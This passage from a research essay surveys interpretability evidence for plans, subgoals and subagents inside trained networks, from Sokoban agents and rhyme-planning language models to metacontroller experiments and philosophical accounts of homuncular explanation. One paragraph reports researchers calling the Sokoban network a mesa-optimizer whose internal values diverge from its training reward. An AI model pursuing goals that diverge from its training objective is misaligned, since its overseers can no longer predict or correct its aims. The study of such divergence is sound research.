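Pictures of the decoded arrows show several routes growing at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the first route would have pushed a box into a corridor the agent needed to pass through, and a longer route replaced it within a few ticks. In another, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the plan changed to send the other elsewhere.

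In some levels, new walls appeared partway through and blocked the obvious route. The agent had not trained on moving walls and its weights were fixed, yet it formed a plan that used another route. This is close to the strict test for a subagent, but it shows only that the whole agent adapts. These levels are also examples and don't establish a success rate.

### Changing the plan

The next step was to alter the plan and see whether the agent followed the altered version. A probe learns a direction in the network's activity for each value it can report. Bush and colleagues added that direction to the memory for a particular square:

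$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here g is the memory at square (x, y) and w_k is the probe's direction for a value such as "never" or "right". The researchers built 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Left alone, it takes the short one. They added "never" along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent then solved the level the long way:

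| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, so the comparison for boxes in the first layer is not very convincing. The gaps in the other comparisons are large. The researchers also specified only the first step of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

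These results support the second meaning, a contextual influence on decisions. An arrow on a square affects the agent's behaviour when the agent or a box reaches that square, and changing the arrow changes the behaviour as predicted.

### How the network builds its plan

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a DRC agent's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights.

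The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square in one layer. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and found that 59 carry routes. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

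The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and mark the squares next to them.
2. Other weights extend each mark by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values. These spread back along a route that runs into a wall and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
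4. If two routes lead away from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon eliminated the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions. This competition does not affect a separate set of long-term channels, so the network can keep a plan for a second box that will cross the same square later. After the researchers multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

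The competing routes for four boxes are four patterns of activity in one shared mechanism, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights on every square and the channels differ by direction, not by box. The routes might look like a group of subagents, each trying to get a box home, but no box has its own set of weights, as a worker does.

A subagent might be a pattern of activity instead of a set of weights. The best candidate would be the activity that spreads out from one target, since it has an endpoint and reroutes around walls. Yet in the level where two boxes were heading for the same target, one box's route changed because the other box needed that target. A part that pursued only its own subgoal would have kept its route. This suggests that the plan serves the whole task, though one hand-built level is thin evidence.

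Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. They argue that it has internal values that differ slightly from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the route channels don't represent a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes because they connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one. Even if the label is right, it applies to the whole network rather than to a subagent within it.

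### A foraging agent that needed help

In Sokoban, the agent sees the entire board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network agent that sees only a 9 × 11 patch of a 96 × 96 arena. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

The agent first explored in widening loops and then returned to places where it had found food. It preferred places it had visited recently, where it had seen more food and met fewer predators. A simple decoder could use the network's activity to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead.

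The network appears to have formed a plan without any assigned subgoals, but its designers had given it an extra training objective: to output its current position. When they removed that objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agent did worse in large arenas. The network had apparently not learned to track its position from the reward alone.

Nobody trained the network to output its future position, so that part of the result still needs explaining. The agent may be planning, or it may behave regularly enough that its current position partly predicts its future one. The evidence for planning comes only from behaviour and decoding, without the interventions that made the Sokoban result persuasive, so it supports at most a represented subgoal.

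### Rhymes and trees in language models

Language models are trained to predict the next word and have no built-in module for planning a sentence. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether they plan ahead anyway. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", a model might select "night" before it starts the second line, or it might write most of that line before selecting a word that rhymes with "fright".

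*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated others, the second line ended differently.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in three families of open models. In the larger models of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although the estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.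 Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did change those two models' rhymes, so they apparently kept using information from that word.

In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text. Replacing only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break reproduced about 90% of the effect. This mechanism is specific and causally important, and it formed without a designer, but it moves information and has no goal that it could pursue by another route.

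Planning a line also involves more than storing a rhyme early. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful only if the stored goal helps to produce the final word and the words in between make that word more likely. A model that stores "night" and uses it to produce the final word, but not to choose the words before it, would meet only the first condition.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, examined whether language models represent hierarchy when they reason. Their main task was to find the shortest path between two points in a small branching tree. They trained one probe to recover how far apart two points were and another to recover how deep each point was. They then removed the directions that the probes had found from the model's activity and, as in the tests on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, compared the damage with that from removing the same number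 of random directions. On school mathematics problems, they used the distance probe and counted only problems that the model had originally solved:

| Model (14 billion weights) | Accuracy lost, probe directions removed | Accuracy lost, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 5.49 points | 2.75 points |
| Chat model | 33.77 points | 6.23 points |

Dawes and colleagues attribute the chat model's larger drop to a more fragile computation, since this model also wrote shorter solutions and was impaired more by the random removal. The larger drop therefore does not mean the model had a richer hierarchy. They caution that the removed directions may merely correlate with the ones the model uses.

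The hierarchy in these experiments is a property of the problem. In the tree task, the prompt includes a drawing of the tree, and a model can represent that one branch lies below another without having a goal for either. The mathematics problems come closer to testing for subgoals, because a step such as finding the price of one apple is a subgoal on the way to the total. However, a language model judged which steps depended on which, so the labels are noisy. The results suggest that models use information about how steps relate, but they don't show that each step has a component working towards it.

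### From a plan to a subagent

The Sokoban agent shows that a network can form and revise a plan without a manager, a worker or a separate reward for either. So at least for this task, a flat network can plan through intermediate steps that nobody built in. But a plan that an agent uses is not itself a subagent, which would use plans of its own. None of these studies shows a part that pursues its subgoal against the rest of the network.

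Someone who expects subagents can fairly reply that few researchers have looked for them. The methods strengthen this objection because they are good at finding the plan a network follows but could miss competing plans. Bush and colleagues labelled their training data with what the agent went on to do. If part of the network pushed towards a different route but the rest outweighed it, the probe would learn to ignore that part. Ma and Rui likewise trained their probes on the rhymes that the models went on to write.

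Removing activity and measuring the loss of accuracy can also miss a part that works against the rest, because removing such a part should improve performance. In one of Dawes and colleagues' tests, on finding the common ancestor of two points in a tree, removing the probe's directions left 17 of 33 correct answers intact, compared with 24 for random directions. But it also corrected 16 of 49 wrong answers, compared with 11 for random directions, so the overall score didn't change. These numbers are too small to suggest that the network contains an opposing part, and disrupting a wrong answer can produce a right one by luck. Still, the test shows why researchers should count improvements as well as losses.

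The Sokoban agent would be a good place to look for subagents, because researchers already know which channels hold its routes. They could use a level where one box must leave the nearest target free for another, add arrows that send the first box to that target anyway, and then stop intervening. If the plan serves the whole task, the network should soon correct the route. If the bad route persisted, that could be because an established route suppresses competing ones. The researchers could check by placing a new wall across the route. If the route then grew around the wall to the same target, even though a better plan for the whole level was available, that would be much harder to explain without something like a subagent.

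## What happens when built-in and emergent hierarchy are tested on the same task?

The options agents that collapsed and the Sokoban network that formed plans were trained on different tasks, so the tasks could explain the difference. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues at Google, comes closest to a direct test. They trained a monolithic network and looked for subgoals in it. They then attached an engineered selector and trained it on the same task in two ways, one of which worked and one of which collapsed.

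### Visiting colours in order

The simpler task uses a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls, all in new positions each time. The agent must step on certain colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong one ends the episode. The colours, numbered 0 to 7, always come in the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7, and each pair counts as one subgoal.

Each training task consists of three pairs, such as 0-1-4-5-2-3. The 16 training tasks leave out some transitions between pairs. For example, 2-3 never directly follows 0-1. The test task, 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, is twice as long as a training task, and none of its five transitions between pairs appears in the training tasks.

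In the harder version, a simulated four-legged robot walks over a 4 × 4 field with four colours and one wall, and the agent controls the force at each of the robot's eight joints. Each colour is a subgoal. The training tasks have three colours and the test task has four, again in an order that never occurs in training.

The training data were recordings of experts. For the grid, Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the shortest routes. For the robot, they used reinforcement learning to train an expert that also received directions to the next colour. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards and no labels for the task or current subgoal.

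A six-layer transformer learned from the grid recordings and an eight-layer recurrent network from the robot's. Both minimised the same loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \Bigl[ -\ln p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) \Bigr]$$

The first term penalizes bad predictions of the expert's next action, a, from the observations so far, o. Giving the correct action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The second term does the same for the next observation, with weight λ. The loss has no term for subgoals, but a network that can work out where the expert is heading will make better predictions.

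### Subgoals in the plain network

Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the expert's current subgoal from each layer of the grid network. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four pairs.

Some of the error behind the 50% accuracy may be unavoidable, because just after the expert starts on a new pair, its moves could fit several destinations. The probes put more probability on the correct pair as the expert's moves made its destination clearer. Comparing the probes with an ideal observer given the same moves would show how much of the error was avoidable.

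The stronger evidence comes from a causal intervention. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which had 256 entries in these networks. The researchers changed it at one layer with a linear controller, a matrix U:

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

They froze the network and used labelled recordings to train a separate matrix for each subgoal. They then switched on the matrices in the order the test task required. With no further training, the network had a high success rate on the longer, recombined tasks.

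The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer. By the later layers, the network may already have turned the subgoal into a choice of action, so changing the subgoal there would be too late to affect that choice.

The researchers optimised these matrices to produce the desired behaviour, whereas the Sokoban researchers added the directions their probes had found. A trained matrix could supply some of the skill itself, and even the restricted matrices for the grid network had roughly 8,000 adjustable numbers each. But the controllers generalised better when the underlying network had trained for longer, which suggests that much of the skill was in the network.

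### Adding a selector

So far, a person had to label the subgoals and switch on the right controller. Kobayashi and colleagues next added a module, the metacontroller, that had to learn both jobs from unlabelled recordings. At each step it works as follows:

1. An encoder proposes a code of eight numbers, drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance it chooses. During this stage of training, the encoder sees the entire recording, including what the expert does later.
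2. A gate decides how far the proposal replaces the current code. It sees only the past.
3. A decoder turns the resulting code into a matrix U, which changes the network's activity as before.

The gate's update is

$$z_t = \beta_t \odot \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) \odot z_{t-1}$$

where z̃ is the proposal, z is the code in use, β lies between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means that the multiplication is done entry by entry. Suppose one entry of the current code is 0.2 and the proposal is 1.0. With β at 0.01, the entry barely moves, to 0.208. With β at 1, the proposal replaces it completely.

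Together, the metacontroller and the network form an options agent. The encoder acts as the selector, each code picks out an option, and the gate does the work of a termination function. The loss for training the metacontroller is

$$L(\phi) = \sum_t \Bigl[ -\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

The first term again rewards good predictions of the expert's actions. The second penalizes the encoder for passing on information, measured by how far its bell curve is from one with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single entry with variance 1, the penalty is 2α if the mean is 2 and zero if the mean is 0. Without this penalty, the encoder could read upcoming actions from the recording and pass them all on.

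The penalty on informative codes also explains why the gate might stay closed most of the time. While the gate is closed, the encoder's proposal has no effect, so the encoder can propose pure noise and avoid the penalty. It needs to propose an informative code only when the current one no longer predicts the expert well. The loss contains no separate penalty for switching.

### Frozen or co-trained

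When the researchers kept the pretrained network frozen, the gate learned to stay almost fully closed and to open when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match between gate openings and subgoal changes as essentially perfect in the robot task, even though the robot moves continuously and its recordings don't mark where one subgoal ends and the next begins.

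They then trained the network and the metacontroller together on the same loss. For most values of α, the selector switched only once, at the very beginning, and kept one code for the whole sequence. The options agents similarly came to use one option for an entire episode.

To compare the two regimes, the researchers varied α and plotted prediction error against the amount of information the encoder sent. With the frozen network, a small increase in information sharply reduced the error at one point, where the switches also began to line up with subgoals. A wide range of α values therefore led to the same sensible solution. The co-trained version showed no such drop. The curves came from one pretrained network per task, with ten training runs of the metacontroller at each setting, and the researchers judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals.

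Co-training did minimise the loss, so the collapse does not look like a simple failure to learn. One possible reason is that, in the grid task, a single code for the whole task at the start takes fewer bits than a separate code for each pair. By a rough count, identifying one of four pairs takes 2 bits, so identifying three pairs separately takes 6, while identifying one of the 16 training tasks takes only 4. The single code works only if the network can learn to unpack it. A frozen network can't learn a new way of reading codes, so the metacontroller has to use whatever the network already responds to. The count is idealised, because a network that remembers the previous pair would need less than 2 bits to identify the next one.

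Outside replication is still limited. According to the notes for *metacontroller*, an open-source version of the method on PyPI, a contributor reproduced interpretable segmentation in BabyAI, a different grid world. The notes include no figures and no repeat of the co-training comparison.

### Learning from a reward at the end

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether the learned codes could help an agent learn the new, longer tasks from reward alone. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. Because the encoder relies on future steps of the sequence, they replaced it with a policy that uses only past ones. This policy picks a code, which steers the network until the gate opens, and then picks another. Reinforcement learning changes only this policy.

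They compared this method with four others, giving each up to a million episodes:

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Frozen network, learned gate | High success rate |
| Frozen network, new code at every step | Some early success, but did not learn from it |
| Co-trained network and metacontroller | Stayed near zero |
| CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method | Stayed near zero |
| Standard fine-tuning of the network's own actions | Stayed near zero |

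Standard fine-tuning failed because the network had only about a one in a million chance of completing a task by sampling its own actions, so it almost never received a reward to learn from. Choosing subgoals instead of single moves shrinks the search. If the codes matched the four pairs in the grid task one to one, a policy choosing among them at random would have a 1 in 4,096 (4⁶) chance of choosing six in the right order. The real codes don't match the pairs this neatly, so the figure is only an illustration.

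The test also disadvantaged standard fine-tuning. The network had learned to imitate experts who never went from 0-1 to 2-3, and the test consisted entirely of such changes. The better the network imitated the experts, the less likely it was to try these changes. The metacontroller's training instead assumed that each new code was independent of the last, which happens to suit a task built by recombining subgoals.

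The version that chose a new code at every step is the most informative control for exploration. Its early successes show that random changes to the network's activity can produce useful behaviour without a working gate. In the robot tasks that Nachum and colleagues studied, better exploration was most of what a hierarchy provided, but here it was not enough. Part of the reason is that the policy has to work out which of its choices earned the final reward. In a simplified version of the learning rule, the update is

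$$r_T \sum_{m=1}^{M} \epsilon_m \nabla_\phi\, \mu(s_m)$$

where r_T is the final reward, M is the number of choices, and ε_m is the random part of choice m. If a task takes 60 steps, choosing every time gives 60 random terms, most of them irrelevant to the outcome. Choosing once per subgoal gives about six.

#### An earlier hierarchy that did not collapse

The failure of CompILE is harder to interpret, because the method worked in its original setting. Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, trained a network to cut recordings into segments and give each segment a code, while also training a sub-policy to reproduce the actions. They guarded against two kinds of collapse, segments of a single step and one segment covering everything, by telling the network what length to expect:

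$$p(b_i \mid b_{i-1}) \propto \frac{e^{-\lambda} \lambda^{\,b_i - b_{i-1}}}{(b_i - b_{i-1})!}$$

Here b marks the boundaries between segments, and λ is the expected segment length. When λ is 10, a 10-step segment is about 276 times as likely a priori as a 1-step segment, and about 730,000 times as likely as a 30-step segment.

In a grid world where an agent had to pick up objects in order, CompILE reliably found the correct boundaries. An agent that used CompILE's sub-policies was the only one to learn this task from a single reward at the end. On a simulated arm that had to touch three targets, CompILE found the exact boundaries 62% of the time, compared with 25% for a method that placed boundaries at surprising actions.

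So joint training does not always destroy a built-in hierarchy. But Kipf and colleagues gave CompILE both the correct number of segments and their typical length, so its success is weak evidence that the parts would have stayed separate without that help. Performance fell slightly when the number was wrong. CompILE's codes also tended to represent locations in the grid, while the tasks were defined by types of object, so the parts it learned were not quite the ones the designers intended.

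Kobayashi and colleagues had to adapt CompILE to their network. Their version started from pretrained weights, allowed up to four segments, and took raw observations as input instead of the network's activity. Its failure could be due to the harder tasks, co-training, or the adaptation.

### Does the collapse say anything about the plain network?

A plain network trained on recordings of the same tasks had developed subgoals that researchers could read and use. The task therefore gives a network reason to form subgoals, and gradient descent can find them, even though the engineered hierarchy collapsed in the co-trained agent. Such a collapse does not show that a monolithic network will lack subgoals.

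The researchers started co-training from random weights in the grid experiment, but from the pretrained network in the robot experiment. That network already contained steerable subgoals, and the hierarchy still collapsed, so a lack of usable subgoals at the start can't explain the collapse.

In the terms of the earlier worked example, this looks like a collapse with a local cause. The plain network and the co-trained agent learned from the same kind of data by the same kind of gradient descent, but only the co-trained agent was penalized for the information it passed through a code. A plain network has no such code, so it isn't under the same pressure to pack everything into one message.

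It is also unclear how much was lost in the collapse. A co-trained network that receives one code for 0-1-4-5-2-3 still has to visit the pairs one at a time, and might represent each of them internally. In that case, the selector would no longer choose each pair, but the network would still have the subgoals. The probes were applied to the plain network, so their results don't show whether this happens in the co-trained one. If probes and interventions found no subgoals left in the co-trained robot network, the collapse would be more worrying, because training would have removed useful structure that was already there.

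The frozen metacontroller's success is more informative about a monolithic network than the success of a separate manager and worker would be, because the metacontroller operates inside the network. It can steer the robot towards a colour only if the network's later layers turn a small change in activity into a long series of suitable joint movements. The gate's timing is weaker evidence, because the recordings had a subgoal structure that the metacontroller could have learned during its own training.

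### Parts without a selector

The plain network had something like options, but it did not combine them in new ways by itself. When it sampled its own actions, it reproduced sequences from the recordings. Recombining the subgoals required either a person with labels or a separately trained metacontroller. These results are evidence that skills emerged, but much weaker evidence that a hierarchy emerged to choose among them.

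The skills were also imperfect. To test them separately, the researchers collected codes that had been active when the robot happened to reach a colour, and inserted them in new situations. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the robot's rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. In another test, the robot had to go from colour 0 directly to colour 1, which never happened in training. The right code raised its success rate from 10% to 24%.

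Some of the robots turned back from another colour when the code was activated. The expert recordings rarely contained such reversals, so the code was doing more than replaying a familiar route. This is good evidence that the code influences which colour the robot approaches. But the researchers activated the code themselves, and did not try suppressing the activity that normally sends the robot to blue.

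A steerable direction is even further from being a subagent. The "go to blue" code is a fixed list of numbers until the gate replaces it. The robot can use it from different starting points because the rest of the network processes the surroundings and computes the movements, as it does for every colour. The experiments did not test whether a separate blue-seeking part would find another route to blue when its usual one failed.

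### Would reward alone have produced the subgoals?

The experts in the recordings were already pursuing subgoals. In the grid task, colours 0 and 1 form a pair only because the experts always visited one after the other, and the gate's switches followed such pairs. The network discovered this structure without labels, but its designers had put it in the data. Predicting an expert's destination is also different from having a destination of one's own, although the same activity can be used to steer the network's actions.

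The metacontroller also needed cleaner data than the plain network. The plain network formed usable subgoals even when the experts sometimes moved at random, but the metacontroller got worse at finding them as the recordings became noisier, so Kobayashi and colleagues trained it on near-optimal behaviour. They caution that their controlled setting may overstate the method's advantage, and they leave tests on larger models to future work.

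A 2026 paper on language models addresses a related question at a larger scale. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) fits models with switching states to the activity of language models, and finds such states before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on rewards for whole answers then strengthens them and makes them last longer. The proposed explanation uses a continuation margin, which compares the value of staying with strategy i with that of the best alternative:

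$$m_i = V_i - \max_{j \ne i} V_j$$

Training on next-word prediction does not directly push this margin above zero, whereas a reward for the whole answer can favour sticking to a coherent strategy. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the effective number of states grew during fine-tuning, peaked about halfway through and then partly fell. On this account, reward amplifies structure that imitation has already produced. The study does not test whether training a selector together with the network would destroy that structure.

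In an older experiment, a hierarchy formed from reward, with no expert to imitate and much less built in. In *Self-organization of action hierarchy and compositionality by reinforcement learning*, Han, Doya and Tani (2020) trained a two-wheeled robot to reach a red, a green and a blue target in that order. The robot could sense all three targets but received no signal indicating which came next, so it had to remember which ones it had reached.

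Its recurrent network had two levels, which used the same kind of averaging as Glass and colleagues' puzzle-solving model, but at different speeds. The lower level received the sensor readings, controlled the wheels, and replaced half of its activity at each step. The upper level replaced only an eighth. After eight steps, an upper neuron keeps about 34% of its original activity and a lower one about 0.4%. The upper level also learned to predict rewards further into the future. But the designers did not program it to set goals, and it had no reward of its own for doing so.

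After training, the robot succeeded more than 95% of the time. Activity in the upper level depended on which target the robot was approaching and followed a similar course in every episode, while activity in the lower level varied more with the details of movement. Han and colleagues then held the upper level of one trained robot at its average activity for a particular target. The robot consistently headed for that target, even when it was the wrong one. Holding the lower level fixed only made the wheels repeat one noisy movement.

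The division of labour helped when the order changed. The robot learned two new orders in 3,000 episodes each, after 12,000 for the original, and could learn the last one even with its lower-level weights frozen. A flat recurrent network of similar size did very well on the first order but worse on the next two. The built-in difference in speed between the two levels also mattered, since swapping their timescales hurt performance badly.

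Both levels learned together in this experiment, and the hierarchy still formed. The slow level couldn't change completely at every step, and the robot needed a lasting memory of its progress. The network also was not penalized for passing information between levels, which may be why it avoided the collapse that Kobayashi and colleagues saw. Their result therefore doesn't show that co-training always destroys hierarchy.

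However, the robot's reward helped it learn each subgoal. As in Sokoban, it received a reward as soon as it completed one, up to 0.8 for reaching red, 2 for green and 5 for blue. In the tasks that Kobayashi and colleagues designed, the only reward comes from completing the whole sequence, which an agent learning from scratch would almost never do. A slow upper level might help such an agent remember a subgoal, but only after something had led the agent to learn one.

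## What does the evidence mean for explanations that divide a mind into smaller agents?

In experiments so far, researchers have found subgoals, plans and skills inside networks, but no part that clearly pursues a goal of its own. Homuncular decomposition still treats the parts of a mind as agents. Philosophers developed this approach long before anyone could examine a large trained network, to answer an argument that seemed to make psychology impossible.

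### The regress and the reply

In *Brainstorms*, a book of essays first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) describes an argument he calls Hume's Problem. To explain intelligent behaviour, psychologists seem to need internal representations, such as a map of a room. But a map is useful only to a reader who understands it and has some purpose in consulting it. Such a reader is a homunculus, a little man in the head. Explaining how the homunculus thinks would take another map and another reader, and so on forever.

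Dennett answers that a homunculus ruins an explanation only if it has all the talents it was supposed to explain, so stupid homunculi are acceptable. A designer splits the intelligent system into subsystems with narrow jobs, then splits those into subsystems with even narrower ones. Eventually a simple machine can do each job, such as remembering whether to answer yes or no. Dennett calls this discharging the homunculi.

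*An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes an imaginary face recogniser that the philosopher William Lycan used to illustrate the method. One part works out the angle of the face, an analyser encodes its features, and a librarian looks for a matching code in memory. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which gives each square a 0 or a 1. The scanner contains a light meter, and the light meter contains light-sensitive chemicals, none of which recognises a face.

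The reply works only if some level needs no intelligence at all, as in Lycan's example. Making each level simpler than the one above doesn't guarantee this. If every homunculus were half as clever as the one above it, the series would run 1, ½, ¼ and never reach zero.

A simple part may also succeed largely because of the format of its instructions. According to Dennett, the more interpretation has already gone into a representation, the less its reader has to do. HIRO's designers express each goal as a distance to travel, which leaves the worker less to interpret.

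The AI researcher Marvin Minsky built a theory of this general kind in *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which a mind consists of many small agents that have no minds themselves. To stack blocks, for example, one agent relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Minsky's and Dennett's theories differ, though. Brockman (1996), in *Intuition Pumps*, quotes Minsky joking that Dennett, whom he greatly admired, didn't understand the society-of-mind theory.

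A homunculus is much simpler than a subagent in the strict sense. For example, a part that stores "yes" or "no" doesn't look for another way to do so when its usual one fails. So even a completely successful homuncular explanation of a network would not show that the network contains subagents.

### Why would a system have parts at all?

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, offers a reason to expect parts in systems that nobody designed. Two watchmakers build watches from 1,000 pieces, and each has a 1% chance of an interruption while adding a piece. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, then combines ten of those, and so on. Each of Hora's units succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90% of the time. Simon estimates that Tempus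 takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (Counting every attempted step gives a figure closer to 2,000, which doesn't affect the argument.)

The argument depends on the units being stable before the watch is finished. In the key-and-door task, picking up the key earns nothing by itself, so training does little to preserve a key-fetching skill until the network can also use the door. Sokoban rewards each box placed on a target, which makes partial skills much more stable. Training also changes all the weights together instead of adding one piece at a time, so the parable is at best a loose guide to what gradient descent will build.

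Simon's other idea, near-decomposability, is more useful here because it gives a way to find parts. A system is nearly decomposable if its components interact strongly inside certain groups and only weakly between them. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. For two rooms with two cubicles each, the rates of heat flow per hour might be

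$$\begin{pmatrix} \cdot & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & \cdot & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 & \cdot & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & \cdot \end{pmatrix}$$

With these invented numbers, a temperature difference inside a room halves in about 20 minutes, while a difference between the rooms takes almost three days to halve. Over an hour or two, each room behaves almost independently. Over a week, one room affects the other only through its average temperature, regardless of how temperatures vary between its cubicles.

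Simon defines the groups by the strength of their interactions rather than their location. Researchers could apply the same definition to a network by disturbing one set of activities and measuring how much the rest change. But a room also fits this definition and has no goals, so finding such a group would show only that the network has a distinct part, not that the part is an agent.

Simon calls any system made of subsystems within subsystems a hierarchy, and reserves "formal hierarchy" for those with a boss at each level. A network could therefore be hierarchical in the broad sense without containing a boss. Simon also warns that we might not be able to understand complex systems that lack a hierarchy, so the networks researchers can explain could be an unrepresentative sample.

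*Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that Simon's picture of social systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* is incomplete because it leaves out the theory of complex adaptive systems, in which the members keep adjusting to one another. Modules that train together also adjust to one another, so a boundary between them early in training may not last.

### An agent made of bosses

Dayan and Hinton built a formal hierarchy of managers for a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single squares, and assigned managers to the regions at each level. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy can give five orders: move north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the current region. The manager at the top can only order a search, and the lowest level can only move.

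Each manager learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates how good each choice is and corrects the estimate based on the result. Each estimate has the form Q(*x*, *g*, *a*), where *x* is the agent's location, *g* is the order from above and *a* is an order the manager might give. An order to go south means nothing to the level below until training, and its meaning then consists entirely of how it changes that level's choices. This is a working example of a discharged homunculus, because a table of numbers has replaced the understanding of orders.

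Two rules keep the levels separate. Under reward hiding, a sub-manager's reward depends only on obeying its orders. Under information hiding, a sub-manager has no access to the order its own manager received, and the manager gets no information about how the sub-manager carried out an order, only whether it succeeded and at what cost.

Reward hiding gives one part of an agent, the sub-manager, its own goal because the training rule scores it on something other than the whole agent's success. The sub-manager's goal can therefore conflict with the whole agent's. Dayan and Hinton describe the result as "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who trained animals with rewards.

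Information hiding preserves the hierarchy by keeping each sub-manager from knowing its manager's own orders. Dayan and Hinton point out that a sub-manager that knew those orders could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. The whole agent would benefit in those cases, but the design prevents it. Nothing prevents such bypassing in a monolithic network, where later layers can often use whatever information earlier layers pass on, and every weight learns from the same score.

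The hierarchy also had drawbacks. In a 32 × 32 maze, the feudal agent learned more slowly than a flat Q-learner at first and then overtook it, though the researchers had made little effort to tune either agent. When they moved the goal, the feudal agent kept searching the old location for a while, then explored efficiently. The trained agent also moved north from one square where south would have been better, because of where the designers had drawn the region boundaries.

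That mistake suggests a way to look for parts in a network that nobody divided. If the parts are real and exchange only limited information, errors should be more common where one part takes over from another. We would have no reason to expect more errors there from a network that planned the entire route as a single problem.

### Do the parts have to be simpler?

The feudal agent breaks a usual rule of homuncular explanation, that agents should get simpler at each level down. Every manager between the top and bottom levels takes an order, gives another and learns from the result. Lower managers handle smaller regions, but their learning method is no simpler. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the agent as setting goals "for an instance of itself".

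Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, explains why this is acceptable for some purposes. An animal may digest its food partly because a parasite inside it digests food too. The parasite helps explain how the animal digested a meal, but not what digestion is. Similarly, a manager's order can explain why the agent went south on a particular occasion, but explaining what it is for a manager to pursue a goal requires, in this case, the Q-learning rule and the reward.

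Figdor goes further in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* and argues that attributing a capacity of the whole to its parts is not a fallacy. Planets and atomic nuclei both rotate, and the equations of angular momentum specify what counts as rotating in both cases. Figdor thinks that mathematical models can do the same for psychological terms, so that scientists can test whether a part of a mind decides or remembers instead of ruling it out in advance.

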